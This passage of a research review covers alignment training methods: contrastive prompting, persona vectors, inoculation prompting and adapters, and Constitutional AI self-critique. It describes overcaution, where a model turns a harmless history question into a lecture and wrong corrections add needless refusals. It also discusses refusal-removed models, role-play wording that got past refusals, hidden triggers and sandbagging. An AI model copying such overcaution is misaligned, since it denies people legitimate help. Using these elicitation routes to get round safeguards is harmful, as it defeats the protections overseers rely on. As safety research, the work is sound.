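RLCD's advantage over same-prompt pairs was large with the 7B generator and small with the 30B one, probably because the larger model was better at labeling similar answers. More surprisingly, with the 7B generator, adding bad answers to the good ones made almost no difference to harmlessness, although it made a large difference to helpfulness. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bad answers, because RLCD also used reinforcement learning, while context distillation used fine-tuning.

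Both generators were base models, so RLCD shows only that a prompt can bring out bad conduct before alignment begins.

### Models with some assistant training

Liu, Bai and colleagues tested DLMA, the method described earlier that scores each pair by how well its answers fit the two prompts, on models a step closer to aligned ones. Their Llama 2 models could follow instructions but had no separate safety training. Paired prompts clearly helped these models. On requests from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with paired prompts in 53% of comparisons and a version trained on same-prompt pairs in 24%.

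The bad prompt did not always produce the worse answer. Asked how to make someone cry, the model suggested cutting onions when given the bad prompt, but when given the good prompt it suggested telling the person that you had never loved them. The score of −6.0 revealed this mistake.

The score is less useful for judging how good an imitation is. Among four published examples, the pair with the highest score, 50.2, had a bad answer that began "By generating content that embarrasses them". The bad prompt described an AI that can "generate any kind of content", so the answer partly repeated its instructions. Repeated wording is much more likely under the prompt it came from, which probably raised the score regardless of how bad the advice was.

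Liu, Bai and colleagues also ran the method three times in a row, which comes closer to testing it on an aligned model. They used GPT-4 to compare each new model with the previous one on two sets of safety prompts.

| Round | PKU-SafeRLHF: new model better / worse / tie | HH-Harmless: new model better / worse / tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% / 8% / 37% | 58% / 19% / 23% |
| 2 | 33% / 23% / 44% | 35% / 29% / 36% |
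| 3 | 21% / 18% / 61% | 17% / 14% / 69% |

By the third round the new model was only three points ahead on either set. This could mean that the model was getting worse at writing bad answers on request, or that the bad answers were as bad as ever and the model had little left to learn from these prompts. Scoring the answers to the bad prompt in each round would help distinguish the two explanations, but the comparisons cover only the finished models.

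In *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025) had safety-trained models write their own harmful requests, then a safe answer and a deliberately toxic answer to each. The instructions for the toxic answers included three worked examples and a set of rules that the model had expanded from a short human-written draft.

The training raises the probability of the safe answer and lowers that of the toxic one, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word):

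$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_j\log\pi_\theta(s_j\mid s_{<j},x)+\lambda\sum_{k\ge k^*}\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(t_k\mid t_{<k},x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $s_j$ and $t_k$ are the tokens of the safe and toxic answers, and $s_{<j}$ and $t_{<k}$ are the tokens before them. $N$ is a normalizing count, and $\lambda$, set to 0.4, weights the toxic half. The second sum starts at $k^*$, the first token where the two answers differ, so that training doesn't penalize an opening they share.

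Harmlessness scores on a multiple-choice test rose by 19.3 points for the base version of Llama 3 8B and by 4.1 points for its aligned version. Llama 2 7B Chat, also aligned, gained 5.2 points. The smaller gains may mean that aligned models wrote weaker toxic answers, but these models also started with higher scores, so they had less room to improve.

The gains don't show that the aligned models wrote toxic answers. If a model gave the same refusal in both halves, there would be no $k^*$, the second sum would vanish, and the method would become ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. Xu and colleagues tested that simpler method on the base version of Llama 2 13B, and it raised harmlessness from 74.1% to 98.3%, the same as the full method. The toxic answers made more difference on other measures, reducing the average harm score of the model's written answers from 0.43 to 0.30 and keeping its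 helpfulness score at 81.4%, whereas safe answers alone lowered it to 76.3%.

Together with the RLCD comparison, this suggests that a model early in its safety training can learn most of its harmlessness from good answers alone. A shortage of bad answers at that stage might matter less than the fading view implies, but it could matter more later, when the remaining faults are subtle and good answers already look much like the model's own.

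Xu and colleagues report no refusal rate for the toxic half. Gemini 1.0 Pro, with adjusted safety settings, wrote the toxic examples that showed each model what to produce, so the models didn't generate that half entirely on their own.

### How well models play villains

Safety training might make a model worse at acting out bad conduct, even when it doesn't refuse. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with fictional characters in *Too Good to be Bad*. They took 800 characters from 325 scenes in existing stories and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort them into four moral levels of 200 characters each. They then gave a model a character's profile and the scene, and told it to perform as an expert actor.

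An AI judge then listed every point where the performance didn't fit the character and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The fidelity score was

$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the ratings, $D_m$ is the highest single rating and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that longer performances offer more chances to slip.

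| Moral level | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop came between flawed heroes and egoists, so models had more trouble with selfishness than with outright malice. Wording the prompt in the first or third person made little difference, and letting models reason before answering didn't help.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. In one scene from a fantasy novel, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. If that pattern is common, a developer who asks an aligned model for manipulation will often get aggression, and the resulting pairs will teach the student to be less aggressive.

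But the drop is modest. The 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains amounts to slightly more than one extra minor lapse per performance. Speaking four fewer lines of dialogue would lower a character's score by the same amount, so villains would also score lower if they simply talked less.

Refusals could explain some or all of the drop in scores from paragons to villains. If models played villains as well as paragons whenever they agreed to, and every refusal scored zero, an 18% refusal rate would produce the entire drop. If the judge instead treated a one-line refusal as a single severe lapse, the refusal would score 2.15 under the formula, and the refusal rate would have to be 56% to produce the same drop. Yi and colleagues framed the task as acting partly to keep refusals from confusing the results, but their main results don't include a count of any refusals that remained.

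The results for individual traits also fit the safety explanation less well than Yi and colleagues suggest. They single out deceit and manipulation. Among villains, deceit had one of the largest average penalties (3.54), close to hypocrisy (3.55) and selfishness (3.52), but manipulation ranked only eighth (3.39). Loyalty had a penalty of 3.43 even in moral paragons, higher than cruelty in villains (3.33). Safety training gives a model no obvious reason to portray loyalty badly, so something else must make some traits hard to portray.

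The comparison between models has a similar problem. Yi and colleagues point out that Claude models, known for strong safety training, rank low at playing villains despite ranking high as chatbots. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored lowest on villains. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.45 points from flawed heroes to egoists and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.48, close to the average drop of 0.43, while Qwen3-Max's fell by 0.65.

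Models from different companies differ in training text, size and writing style as well as in alignment, so a ranking can't isolate the effect of alignment. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection, and models may have had less practice with them before safety training. Selfish and scheming characters may also be harder for both people and models to write. To rule out these explanations, the study would need scores for the same models before safety training.

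### Traits that survive under a refusal

A model that doesn't show a trait may still be able to produce it. The copy of Llama 3.1 8B with refusal removed readily gave harmful answers, so safety training had blocked that ability without erasing it. Giving dangerous instructions is different from acting with malice or deceit, but research on persona vectors offers evidence about traits like these.

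A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. To find the direction for a trait, researchers write some prompts that call for the trait and others that call for its opposite. They put the same questions to the model under both, record the activity at one layer, and average it over the tokens of each answer. The vector is the difference between the two groups:

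$$v=\frac{1}{|A^+|}\sum_{y\in A^+}h(y)-\frac{1}{|A^-|}\sum_{y\in A^-}h(y)$$

$A^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait, $A^-$ is the set that don't, and $h(y)$ is the model's average activity for answer $y$. Steering, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's activity while it writes, should make the trait stronger. If it does, the model can express the trait even when ordinary questions don't bring it out.

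The calculation only works if the answers in $A^+$ really show the trait. Suppose a fraction $f$ of them are refusals. Let $m_+$, $m_-$ and $m_r$ be the average activity for answers with the trait, answers without it and refusals. The result is then

$$v=(1-f)(m_+-m_-)+f(m_r-m_-)$$

When some of the answers meant to show a trait are refusals, the part of the vector that represents the trait shrinks, and the rest points towards whatever distinguishes a refusal from an ordinary good answer. Researchers therefore use a judge model to score each answer, and drop those that show too little of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also required answers to be coherent. If too few answers pass, researchers can't compute a vector for that trait.

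This filtering is necessary, but it leaves gaps in the data most relevant to the question about aligned models. For example, in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models 275 roles to play and collected 1,200 answers for each. They dropped any role with fewer than ten usable answers. Their judge used the same label for refusing a role and failing to take it on, so the labels can't show why a role was dropped.

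Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, counted such failures among their results. They tested 53 traits in two models, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it averaged at least 70 without steering and steering added little, and steerable if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. They called it intractable if steering couldn't raise it by that much or if the model wouldn't supply the examples.

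Of 19 general personality traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen, 3 were natural and none were intractable. In the OpenAI model, 7 were steerable, 7 were natural and 4 were intractable. The remaining trait, "evil", had no vector because the model refused to write examples when that word appeared in its instructions, which left $A^+$ empty.

The trait was still present in the model despite that empty set. A direction taken from a less safety-trained relative brought the trait out in the original model, although some refusals remained. So for this model and trait, bad examples were hard to get mainly because the model refused, not because it lacked a representation of the trait.

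Milder bad conduct was easier to bring out. Zeng, Emami and Choi included 17 clinician traits, and a psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked ten of them as undesirable, such as offering reassurance too early. Neither model showed any of the ten strongly by default, but steering amplified nearly all of them. Across the study, exaggeration, sycophancy and making things up were among the traits that steering increased most. A developer might therefore find it harder to get an aligned model to act out open malice than the everyday faults that alignment training also tries to remove.

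These results come from only two models, and gpt-oss-20b judged both its own answers and Qwen's. Zeng and colleagues also didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same size, which would have shown how much of each change was specific to the trait. Their "intractable" label has the same weakness as the role-play labels above, since it covers both a model that refuses and one that tries but fails.

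Steering shows that some internal change can produce the trait, but it doesn't show that a prompt can, and a developer using contrastive prompts has only the prompt. A developer with access to the weights could instead use steered answers as the rejected half of each pair. This would avoid refusals without a second model, although strong steering can make the writing less coherent.

### When the directions form

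If these directions existed before alignment, safety training would have to erase them to remove the ability, and the evidence so far suggests that it mostly doesn't. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) across 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They described a character called Alex in the third person and had these base models continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", rather than giving them instructions.

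Useful directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The direction for evil was close to full strength almost immediately, while the one for humor was still weak at the end of pretraining.

Early vectors, taken from base checkpoints, also strengthened the trait in the finished assistant. The vectors changed during training, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 unrelated directions. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results, except that most of its pretraining vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

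The study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues comes closest to a comparison before and after alignment, because Olmo's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of later training. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced the effect of steering only for impoliteness. The next stage, DPO, reduced the effect for evil and sycophancy, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. The researchers conclude that later training adjusts how strongly the model expresses a trait without removing the trait's direction.

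Their measure of steering's effect is the trait's score with steering minus its score without it, so the effect can shrink either because steering does less or because the model shows more of the trait on its own. The smaller effect on sycophancy could therefore partly reflect the rise in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found during Olmo's DPO stage. This explanation is less likely for evil, which the model rarely shows by default.

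Lu and colleagues found further signs that alignment leaves other characters in place. They reduced the differences between roles to a few main axes, which were nearly the same in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. Because the base model was reading answers written by the chat model, this shows that both represent the differences between characters in similar ways, not that they act equally well. In each chat model, the most important axis tracked how closely a role resembled the model's usual assistant. Moving a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on other characters fully. They conclude that later training ties a model only loosely to the assistant character.

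None of these studies measured how convincingly a model acts out a trait on request. A model could represent deceit clearly and still write unconvincing lies, either because it has had little practice writing good ones or because training has pushed its writing toward an open, explanatory style. The persona-vector results make it unlikely that models lose the ability completely, but they don't rule out the loss of skill that Yi and colleagues suspect.

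Refusal remains a practical obstacle. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed short stories about evil characters as examples for their prompts, leading models routinely refused to write them. They instead generated drafts with a copy of Llama 3 8B that had its refusals removed, then edited the drafts by hand.

### A test that could settle it

The clearest test would give the same requests for bad conduct to one model before and after safety training, and count refusals separately from poor imitations of that conduct. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, recommend a third count for incoherent answers, which a single safety score can wrongly count as safe behavior.

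The quality scores should cover only requests that both versions accepted. An aligned model will probably refuse the most harmful requests first, so the requests it accepts will be easier. Averaging each version's scores over all the requests it accepted could therefore hide a loss of skill.

Safety training can also change a model's acting in general, for instance by making all its characters more polite. The test therefore needs good characters as a control:

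$$\Delta=(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}})-(G_{\text{after}}-G_{\text{before}})$$

$B$ and $G$ are the average quality of the bad and good performances. If both fall by the same amount, $\Delta$ is zero and the model has become worse at acting overall. A clearly negative value would mean that safety training had specifically damaged its ability to imitate bad conduct. The 800 characters from Yi and colleagues and the released stages of Olmo 3 would be enough for a first version. Human raters should check a sample of the scores, and the performances should be about the same length.

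Such a test would also need more than one kind of prompt. With the base version of Olmo 3, 72% of the answers based on a description of Alex passed the filter for evil, but only 28% of the stories and 14% of the dialogues did. This model had no safety training, so a low score with one kind of prompt is weak evidence of what a model can do. Fine-tuning the model briefly on a few strong examples, which can also expose sandbagging, would help show whether it still had a skill that the prompts failed to bring out.

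Even a convincing performance of bad conduct may be the wrong example to train on. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil from descriptions, dialogues and stories. Each vector could strengthen the trait, but their cosine similarities with one another were below 0.5, so different requests bring out different versions of it. Those versions don't necessarily match how the model misbehaves unprompted. For example, a model asked to be sycophantic may praise the user heavily, while its unprompted sycophancy consists of leaving out the main flaw in the user's plan. The raters would need to compare the performances with some of the model's unprompted failures to tell whether training on the performances would help with those failures.

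## Whether training against a trait works when the model will not show it

Having a model act out bad conduct on request is useful only if it helps training change how the model ordinarily behaves. Inoculation prompting is the most direct test of this. A developer fine-tunes a model on data that contains an unwanted trait, with a prompt asking for that trait added to every example. When the prompt is removed after training, the model shows less of the trait than it would have after the same training without the prompt. Researchers can measure how strongly each prompt brings out the trait before training, then check whether the stronger prompts reduce it more afterwards. If they do, inoculation should work less well on a model that refuses such prompts.

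In most of these experiments the unwanted behavior is already in the data, so the model doesn't have to write it. They therefore test whether training against a trait works only if the model will show it, which is a separate question from who writes the bad examples.

### Asking for a trait to keep it out

Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally this teaches a model both habits. But when the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left the answers unchanged, the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals, once the instruction was removed.

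Their explanation is that training changes a model most where it predicts the data poorly. Without the instruction, the model doesn't predict the Spanish answers, and training can correct this by making it speak Spanish everywhere. With the instruction, the model already predicts Spanish, so training does little to change its general behavior. It still learns the capitals because the instruction doesn't lead it to predict them.

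The same method also works on more serious traits. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect on three datasets with a single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant".

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, sketch a mathematical version of this explanation. In simplified notation, it is

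$$a'=a+k\,(t-e)$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the strength of the trait in ordinary use before and after training, $t$ is its strength in the training data, and $e$ is its strength when the untrained model gets the inoculation prompt. Training under the prompt moves the trait from $e$ to $t$, and $k$ is the share of that change that carries over to ordinary use.

Suppose that on a scale of 0 to 100, $a$ is 5, $t$ is 90 and $k$ is 0.8. If a prompt raises the trait to 80 before training, the trait ends at 13 in ordinary use. If the model refuses the prompt, $e$ stays at 5 and the trait ends at 73. Training with no prompt would bring it to 90. Wichers and colleagues estimated $k$ for GPT-4.1 mini from 32 combinations of prompts, data and traits, and found it consistently close to 1. If $k$ were exactly 1, the trait would end at 90 with the refused prompt, the same as with no prompt.

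The formula also predicts that a prompt that brings out a good trait will suppress that trait too, which is unwanted. When the data were playful and brief, the model still learned almost all the playfulness under a prompt for brevity. But a prompt for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy from empathetic and playful data, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

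Refusals would matter less under a rival explanation, which someone who worked on the project describes in a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, an online post about the method. This original theory was that the prompt makes the instructions match the behavior that training rewards, so the model doesn't learn to disobey. A prompt could do that even if the model never acted on it. The commenter came to think that the prompt instead works by making the model behave worse than the training data, which requires the model to act on it.

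### Does stronger elicitation protect better?

Wichers and colleagues tested many prompts in several settings. They measured how much each prompt brought out the unwanted behavior before training, and correlated this with how well the model behaved after training with that prompt.

| Unwanted behavior | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
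| Agreeing with a user's wrong math answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Writing abusive replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.57 means that elicitation accounts for about a third of the variation between prompts, and one of 0.90 means it accounts for about four-fifths. The calculations include neutral and unrelated prompts, so each correlation partly reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts.

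In the math setting, every prompt that failed to raise sycophancy above its starting level also failed to protect. Three prompts elicited a lot of sycophancy but still protected poorly, so eliciting it was not enough. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

The link had two exceptions. With Mixtral, showing the model an example of a cheating solution elicited no cheating but still protected well. With the base version of Qwen 2 7B, no prompt elicited any cheating, yet prompts that asked for it protected much better than unrelated ones. With two of the four prompts, the model performed better after training entirely on cheating solutions than it had before training.

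Wichers and colleagues think the prompts elicited no cheating from the Qwen base model because base models don't reliably follow instructions. The fine-tuning was also meant to teach the model to follow instructions, so the prompts may have started to elicit cheating partway through. If so, a test before training underestimates how much cheating a prompt will elicit during it. A safety-trained model might also start complying during training, because harmful fine-tuning data can weaken its refusals.

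A prompt can also appear to protect against a trait without eliciting it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training under any fixed prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so both good and bad traits fade when the prompt is removed. This corresponds to a lower $k$ in the formula. Rephrasing the prompt across examples restored the wanted trait but also brought back more of the unwanted one. The tie to a fixed prompt could explain part of the Mixtral exception, but it can't explain why unrelated prompts did so much worse for Qwen.

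Experiments that change what a prompt means to the model give better evidence that elicitation itself matters. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5 7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. After this training, but not before it, the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction. The prompt "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals.

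O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did something similar with an invented word. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a special "quarantine" mode, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with a prompt saying the model was in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% without the document training. Using the same words in the prompt without teaching the model their meaning did not reduce misalignment. But ordinary inoculation prompting worked better overall, and the results did not hold reliably for models of 30 and 550 billion parameters.

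For sycophancy, the link looks weaker in later work. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the math test to block shortcuts and found that elicitation only weakly predicted which prompts would work. It also found that the best placement of the prompts cut agreement with wrong answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, but models gave a genuine correction less than 0.6% of the time. Instead, they refused, avoided taking a position, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's mistake. Less sycophancy on a simple measure therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned to correct the user honestly.

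*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared models with more and less aligned starting points. It used two 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining data had been chosen to encourage good behavior, and one ordinary model. Strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all three. This is evidence against the idea that any improvement in alignment weakens the method. But without inoculation all three models were about equally misaligned, so the special pretraining had not made the first two more resistant to this data. The method is also harder to apply to a model that refuses the inoculation prompt.

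### Supplying the trait without a prompt

The formula doesn't require a prompt. Anything that makes the model show the trait during training, and that a developer can remove later, should have a similar effect.

In preventative steering, researchers add a persona vector for the unwanted trait to the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, and stop adding it when training ends. This reduces the training pressure to shift the weights toward the trait.

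Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that preventative steering gave only partial protection. They fine-tuned three models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%. At the strongest steering they tried, sycophancy was still between 28% and 76%, and hallucination between 70% and 95%.

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on resistance to attacks, which it was not meant to change. On Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4%. Much of this drop may only have undone damage from the hallucination data, which seemed to weaken refusals. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded slightly more often with the sycophancy vector (11.9%) than without it (8.2%). So a vector can affect more than the trait a developer wants to supply, and the side effects can make a model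 harder or easier to attack.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, put the trait into a removable set of weights instead. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on data that contain both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
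3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

For a single weight matrix $W_0$, the model uses these weights in the second step and after the third:

$$W_{\text{training}}=W_0+B_uA_u+B_tA_t,\qquad W_{\text{released}}=W_0+B_tA_t$$

The frozen adapter $B_uA_u$ produces the unwanted trait, and the adapter $B_tA_t$ learns the task. Each is a product of two small matrices. Because the frozen adapter already produces the trait, training puts less pressure on the task adapter to learn it.

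Riché and colleagues also tried two versions with learned gates, which set how strongly the frozen adapter is applied to each token. In one version, the gate also weakens the task adapter wherever it strengthens the frozen one.

A random adapter of the same size gave almost no protection, and an adapter with an unrelated trait helped much less than one with the relevant trait. So the protection comes mainly from the trait itself. An adapter also contains no instructions or permission, which is evidence against the original theory that inoculation works by making bad behavior count as obedience.

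### Three cases where prompts fail

Riché and colleagues designed three settings in which a prompt could not reliably bring out the unwanted trait. Each has a different cause.

| Model and unwanted trait | Why prompting fails | Inoculation prompt | Preventative steering | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, writing in a cipher | The model lacks the ability | Did not prevent it | Worked well | Worked well |
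| Qwen2.5 7B, hate speech | Safety training makes the model refuse | Did not prevent it | Worked well | Worked well |
| Gemma 2 27B base, sycophancy | The model follows instructions poorly | Did not prevent it | Did not prevent it | Partly prevented it |

The cipher shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on, so the French word "oui" becomes "vcr". The training answers were all in enciphered French, and the aim was for the models to learn French but not the cipher. Models trained with the adapters learned to speak French but did not reliably learn to encipher it, even though their training data contained no unenciphered French words.

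The hate speech setting most closely resembles the problem of an aligned model that won't misbehave. The inoculation prompt told the model to include a hateful sentence in every answer. The model refused, and training with that prompt did not keep hate speech out of its later answers. Fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals, but evidently not enough for the prompt to work. The adapter worked because direct training on examples can produce a trait that a model refuses to show when asked.

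Refusal therefore removes one way of eliciting the trait, but a developer who can change the weights can still train the trait into a removable part of the model. This training requires examples of the trait. For hate speech, Riché and colleagues used 4,586 answers from an uncensored version of Qwen3 32B, so their success also depended on another model, as in the methods that take part of their contrast from a retained checkpoint or a helpful-only model. For broadly misaligned advice, the ordinary Qwen3 32B rewrote harmless answers into bad ones when asked. Whether a developer needs an uncensored model depends on how readily ordinary models will write examples of the trait.

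The developer may be able to use one stored collection of bad answers for many training runs, because adapters trained on general conversations worked about as well as adapters trained on the task's questions. The collection could remain useful even after newer models stop writing such answers, as long as it still covers the faults those models have.

The steering results suggest that weak examples from the model itself can sometimes be enough to extract a useful vector. Riché and colleagues normally kept only pairs of the model's own answers that differed clearly in the trait. No pair met this standard in any of the three settings, so they used the pairs with the largest differences instead. The resulting vectors still worked in two of the settings, the cipher and hate speech.

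Averaged across nine settings, including the six where prompts were not designed to fail, adapters were best at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. But the confidence intervals on these averages are wide, and Riché and colleagues say they can't draw firm conclusions beyond the settings they tested. The comparison somewhat favored prompting and steering, because in four settings the researchers reported the best of three versions of each but did not do the same for adapters.

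The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering did. The gated versions kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less.

A better prompt can also overcome some refusals. In the settings with harmful advice, instructions such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" often failed to elicit misconduct. The researchers tried ten rephrasings, and "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" elicited the most misconduct. A developer whose first prompt fails could try role-play instructions like this before using an adapter.

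### When the trait comes back

A model can pass ordinary tests after inoculation and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5 7B against emergent misalignment on five datasets. With no system prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate rose to 48.1%.

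Harmless prompts can have the same effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler. In most runs, the trained model rarely or never identified as Hitler without a prompt, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

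Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would bring the behavior back. They measured how similar the model's internal activity under each prompt was to its average activity on the inoculated training examples. For misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often the behavior returned, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. A developer with access to the weights could use this measure to choose which prompts to test.

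The problem seems to be smaller when a model trains on bad answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B write deliberately false answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set under an inoculation prompt. When they tested it with that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own answers and 22% after training on Qwen's. After training on its own answers, it also showed no measurable misalignment under harmless prompts similar to the inoculation prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same benefit, but Qwen3 32B did not. For some models, a developer who gets bad examples from another model may therefore leave stronger hidden triggers than one whose own model will still write them.

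Discarding an adapter should leave fewer triggers, because training included no special prompt that the model could associate with the trait. In their three main tests, Riché and colleagues found several new triggers with inoculation prompts but none with the plain adapter. The gated adapters left some triggers, though weaker ones. None of these methods stops a model from showing the trait when someone explicitly asks for it.

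A small number of clean examples can also help. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) identified the 5% of training examples that had the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated these examples to make up 25% of training, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and inoculated the rest. Compared with standard inoculation, this made the unwanted trait less frequent under prompts that didn't ask for it in all six settings, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. The unwanted trait returned much more often when bad examples were included in the clean set by mistake, while mistakenly inoculating clean examples did little harm. A developer using this method should therefore leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

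## Whether self-critique weakens or improves with alignment

In Constitutional AI, a model critiques and rewrites its own drafts, without having to act out bad conduct, and the developer trains it on the results. This works only if a draft has a flaw that the model can see and is willing to name. Alignment makes flawed drafts rarer, but it may also make the model better at seeing flaws and more willing to point them out. Whether self-critique weakens depends on which effect is larger.

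### When few drafts are flawed

Suppose a critic catches 80% of flawed drafts and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones. The share of its corrections that are right is

$$P=\frac{qt}{qt+(1-q)f}$$

where $q$ is the share of drafts with a flaw, $t$ is the share of flawed drafts that the critic catches, and $f$ is the share of sound drafts that it wrongly objects to. The table applies this to 10,000 drafts.

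| Drafts with a flaw | Flawed drafts corrected | Sound drafts "corrected" | Corrections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The critic is equally accurate in every row. With 1% of drafts flawed, catching every flaw would raise the share of corrections that are right only from 14% to 17%. Restoring that share to 80% would require cutting the rate of wrong objections to sound drafts from 5% to 0.2%. So as a model gets safer, avoiding wrong objections matters more than catching the last few flaws.

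A wrong correction does little harm if it only rewords the draft. Other wrong corrections add a pointless warning, remove correct information or turn a helpful answer into a refusal, and fine-tuning on them teaches the model to make the same mistakes on similar harmless questions. Preference training can do more damage because it also trains the model to avoid the sound draft.

If a right correction does good $g$ and a wrong one does harm $c$, the average net benefit per draft is $qtg-(1-q)fc$. When 20% of drafts are flawed, training is worthwhile unless a wrong correction does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. When 1% are flawed, that limit falls from four times to about one-sixth. Training could still be worthwhile then if the remaining flaws are dangerous and most wrong corrections are mild.

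Bad feedback can also do more damage with each revision. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested a system that revised its answers using feedback from a judge that was not shown the material the answers had to respect. The revised answers were worse than the first drafts on instruction following and question answering, and on instruction following the loss grew with every round. The judge's access to information affected the results more than which of three judges was used, so some wrong corrections come from missing information rather than a weak critic.

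### A small model that corrects itself

Zhang's *Constitution or Collapse?*, which replicates Constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B, includes a draft response that arguably needed no correction. When asked about history's most effective bank robbers, the model began a list with John Dillinger. It then wrote a critique that cited nothing offensive in the draft but faulted the question for hinting at admiration for criminals. Its revision replaced the list with a lecture on the severity of crime. A model trained on many revisions like this would learn to lecture people who ask about history.

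Zhang trained the model on 10,000 revised conversations and 5,000 preference pairs. The fall in attack success described earlier came with a 9.8% drop in helpfulness, from an average MT-Bench score of 6.05 out of 10 to 5.46. Scores for first answers fell by only 0.2 points, while scores for answers to follow-up questions fell by 1.0. Needless refusals may explain part of the drop, as may the repeated closing lines, which are the collapse in the paper's title.

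Zhang concludes from the collapse that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. One 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for this, especially since filtering the repeated emojis out of its revisions might have prevented the collapse. A shortage of flawed drafts probably didn't limit self-improvement either, because most attacks on the starting model succeeded.

### When a model's judgement doesn't improve

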